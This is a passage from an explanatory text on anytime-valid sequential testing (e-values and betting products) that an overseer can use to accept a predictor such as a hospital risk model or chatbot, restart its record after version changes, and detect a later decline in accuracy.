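| 8 | Miss | 2.68 |
| 9–12 | 4 hits | 17.59 |
| 13 | Hit | 28.15 |

The predictor passes at the thirteenth prediction, with 11 hits. If that prediction had been a miss, the product would have dropped to about 7, and the overseer could have continued testing. A predictor whose true accuracy is 80 percent needs about 17 predictions on average to pass, and the fastest way to pass is to get seven hits in a row.

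The method also works with probabilities and with any baseline. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) gives the general factor for each case as the probability the new model assigned to the actual outcome, divided by the probability the old one assigned to it. When the software puts a patient's risk of deteriorating at 30 percent and the ward's old checklist puts it at 5 percent, the factor is 6 if the patient deteriorates and about 0.74 if not. A forecast of 0 percent for an event that then happens makes the product zero permanently, so the software should never forecast 0 or 100 percent.

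The overseer can stop the test for any reason, statistical or not. According to *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020), the guarantee holds even when someone else decides when to stop, as long as the decision doesn't depend on future data. For example, a hospital can end the test because its budget ran out, or extend it because the result was close.

A predictor that passes may still be more likely to be guessing than skilled. If 10 of 1,000 predictors are skilled and all of them pass, up to 50 of the 990 guessers may pass too, so as many as five in six of those that pass could be guessing. An overseer who starts out giving a predictor a 1 percent chance of being skilled, and wants to reach 90 percent, needs a product of about 890. A predictor with 80 percent accuracy takes about 36 predictions to reach that product.

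The stated skill also matters, and the overseer must set it beforehand. With factors of 1.6 and 0.4, the product tends to shrink for any predictor that is right less than about 66 percent of the time, so one that is right 60 percent of the time will probably fail even though it beats a coin. To remedy this, the overseer can split the starting dollar among several bets, such as 25 cents each on accuracies of 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent, and add up the winnings. Ramdas and colleagues note that the guarantee still holds under such averaging if the weights are chosen before anyone sees the data.

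Averaging also works when a developer tests 32 versions. If each version has its own product and the overseer requires the average to reach 20, a version with a product of 640 is enough on its own, but one with a product of 20 is not. Predictions that depend on the same event should still count as a single bet.

A threshold of 20 lets an overseer stop at any time, but it is a little stricter than necessary if they commit to a final date. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that they can then use a lower threshold and still look as often as they like before that date. Going past the date could break the guarantee.

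### Starting a new record after a change

A record applies only to one version of the predictor, used in one way on one population. The hospital needs a new record if it changes the alert threshold, or if someone rewrites a chatbot's instructions. New laboratory equipment or a different mix of patients can matter just as much, even if the software stays the same. After any such change, the running product should go back to 1.

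If the record restarts with each version, a system that its developer updates every two weeks will never build up much of one, but the overseer can still take earlier versions into account. If they did well, the new version deserves a higher prior, so it may need less new evidence to justify the same confidence. Others can question that prior, whereas adding the old version's hits to the new one's total hides the assumption that performance carries over.

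For important uses, the hospital can ask the vendor to keep one version fixed for a set period. It can then run the new version silently on the same patients, take the ratio of the probabilities the two versions gave to each patient's actual outcome, and multiply these ratios together. When both versions give a patient the same risk, the ratio is 1, so only patients on whom they disagree affect the result. This comparison often needs fewer cases than testing the new version from scratch, and the hospital keeps using the tested version in the meantime.

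This only works if the overseer hears about the change. A contract should require the vendor to announce updates. If a chatbot's provider can replace the model without notice, the overseer should treat the chatbot's record as provisional and regularly rerun a fixed set of questions to see whether the answers have changed.

### Detecting a later decline

A predictor can also get worse without any announced change, and its past success will hide the decline. Suppose it was right in 80 of its first 100 predictions but is now no better than a coin flip. If it gets 10 of the next 20 right, its overall hit rate is still 75 percent, which is not significantly different from 80 percent on a standard test of the full record.

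To detect the decline, the overseer bets instead that accuracy has fallen from 80 to 50 percent. Each hit now multiplies the product by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each miss by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. This bet is fair if the predictor is still right 80 percent of the time, because 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1, so a high product is evidence of decline.

The overseer has to restart the bet from time to time. If it had started with the first prediction, 80 hits and 20 misses would have shrunk the product to a few billionths. The predictor would then have to perform at chance for about 100 predictions before the product reached 20.

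One solution is to start a new product at 1 each quarter and raise the alarm at 80. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 1 in 80 each quarter and 5 percent over a year. If the decline began at the start of a quarter, 10 hits and 10 misses would bring the product to 87, so the alarm would sound by the twentieth prediction, while the overall hit rate still looked respectable.

A smaller decline takes longer to detect. This bet assumes that accuracy falls to 50 percent, so if it falls only to 70 percent, the product will usually shrink. An overseer who wants to detect the smaller decline should place part of the money on a fall to 70 percent and expect to wait for many more cases.

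A decline in the program's accuracy is harder to catch when outcomes arrive late. A lender whose borrowers take years to default will learn of the decline long after making the bad loans. It can watch for earlier signs, such as a jump in the share of applicants the program approves or a rise in missed first payments. These signs do not prove that the program has become less accurate, since the applicants may have changed, but they are a reason to review a sample of cases by hand.

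An alarm is a reason to investigate before abandoning the predictor. On a ward, it may only mean that nurses have become better at acting on alerts, which the hospital can check by hiding some alerts from them. The acceptance rule should specify what happens during the investigation. Going back one step is usually safest. For example, if a low score had replaced a routine check, the hospital would restore the check until the predictor passed again on a new record.
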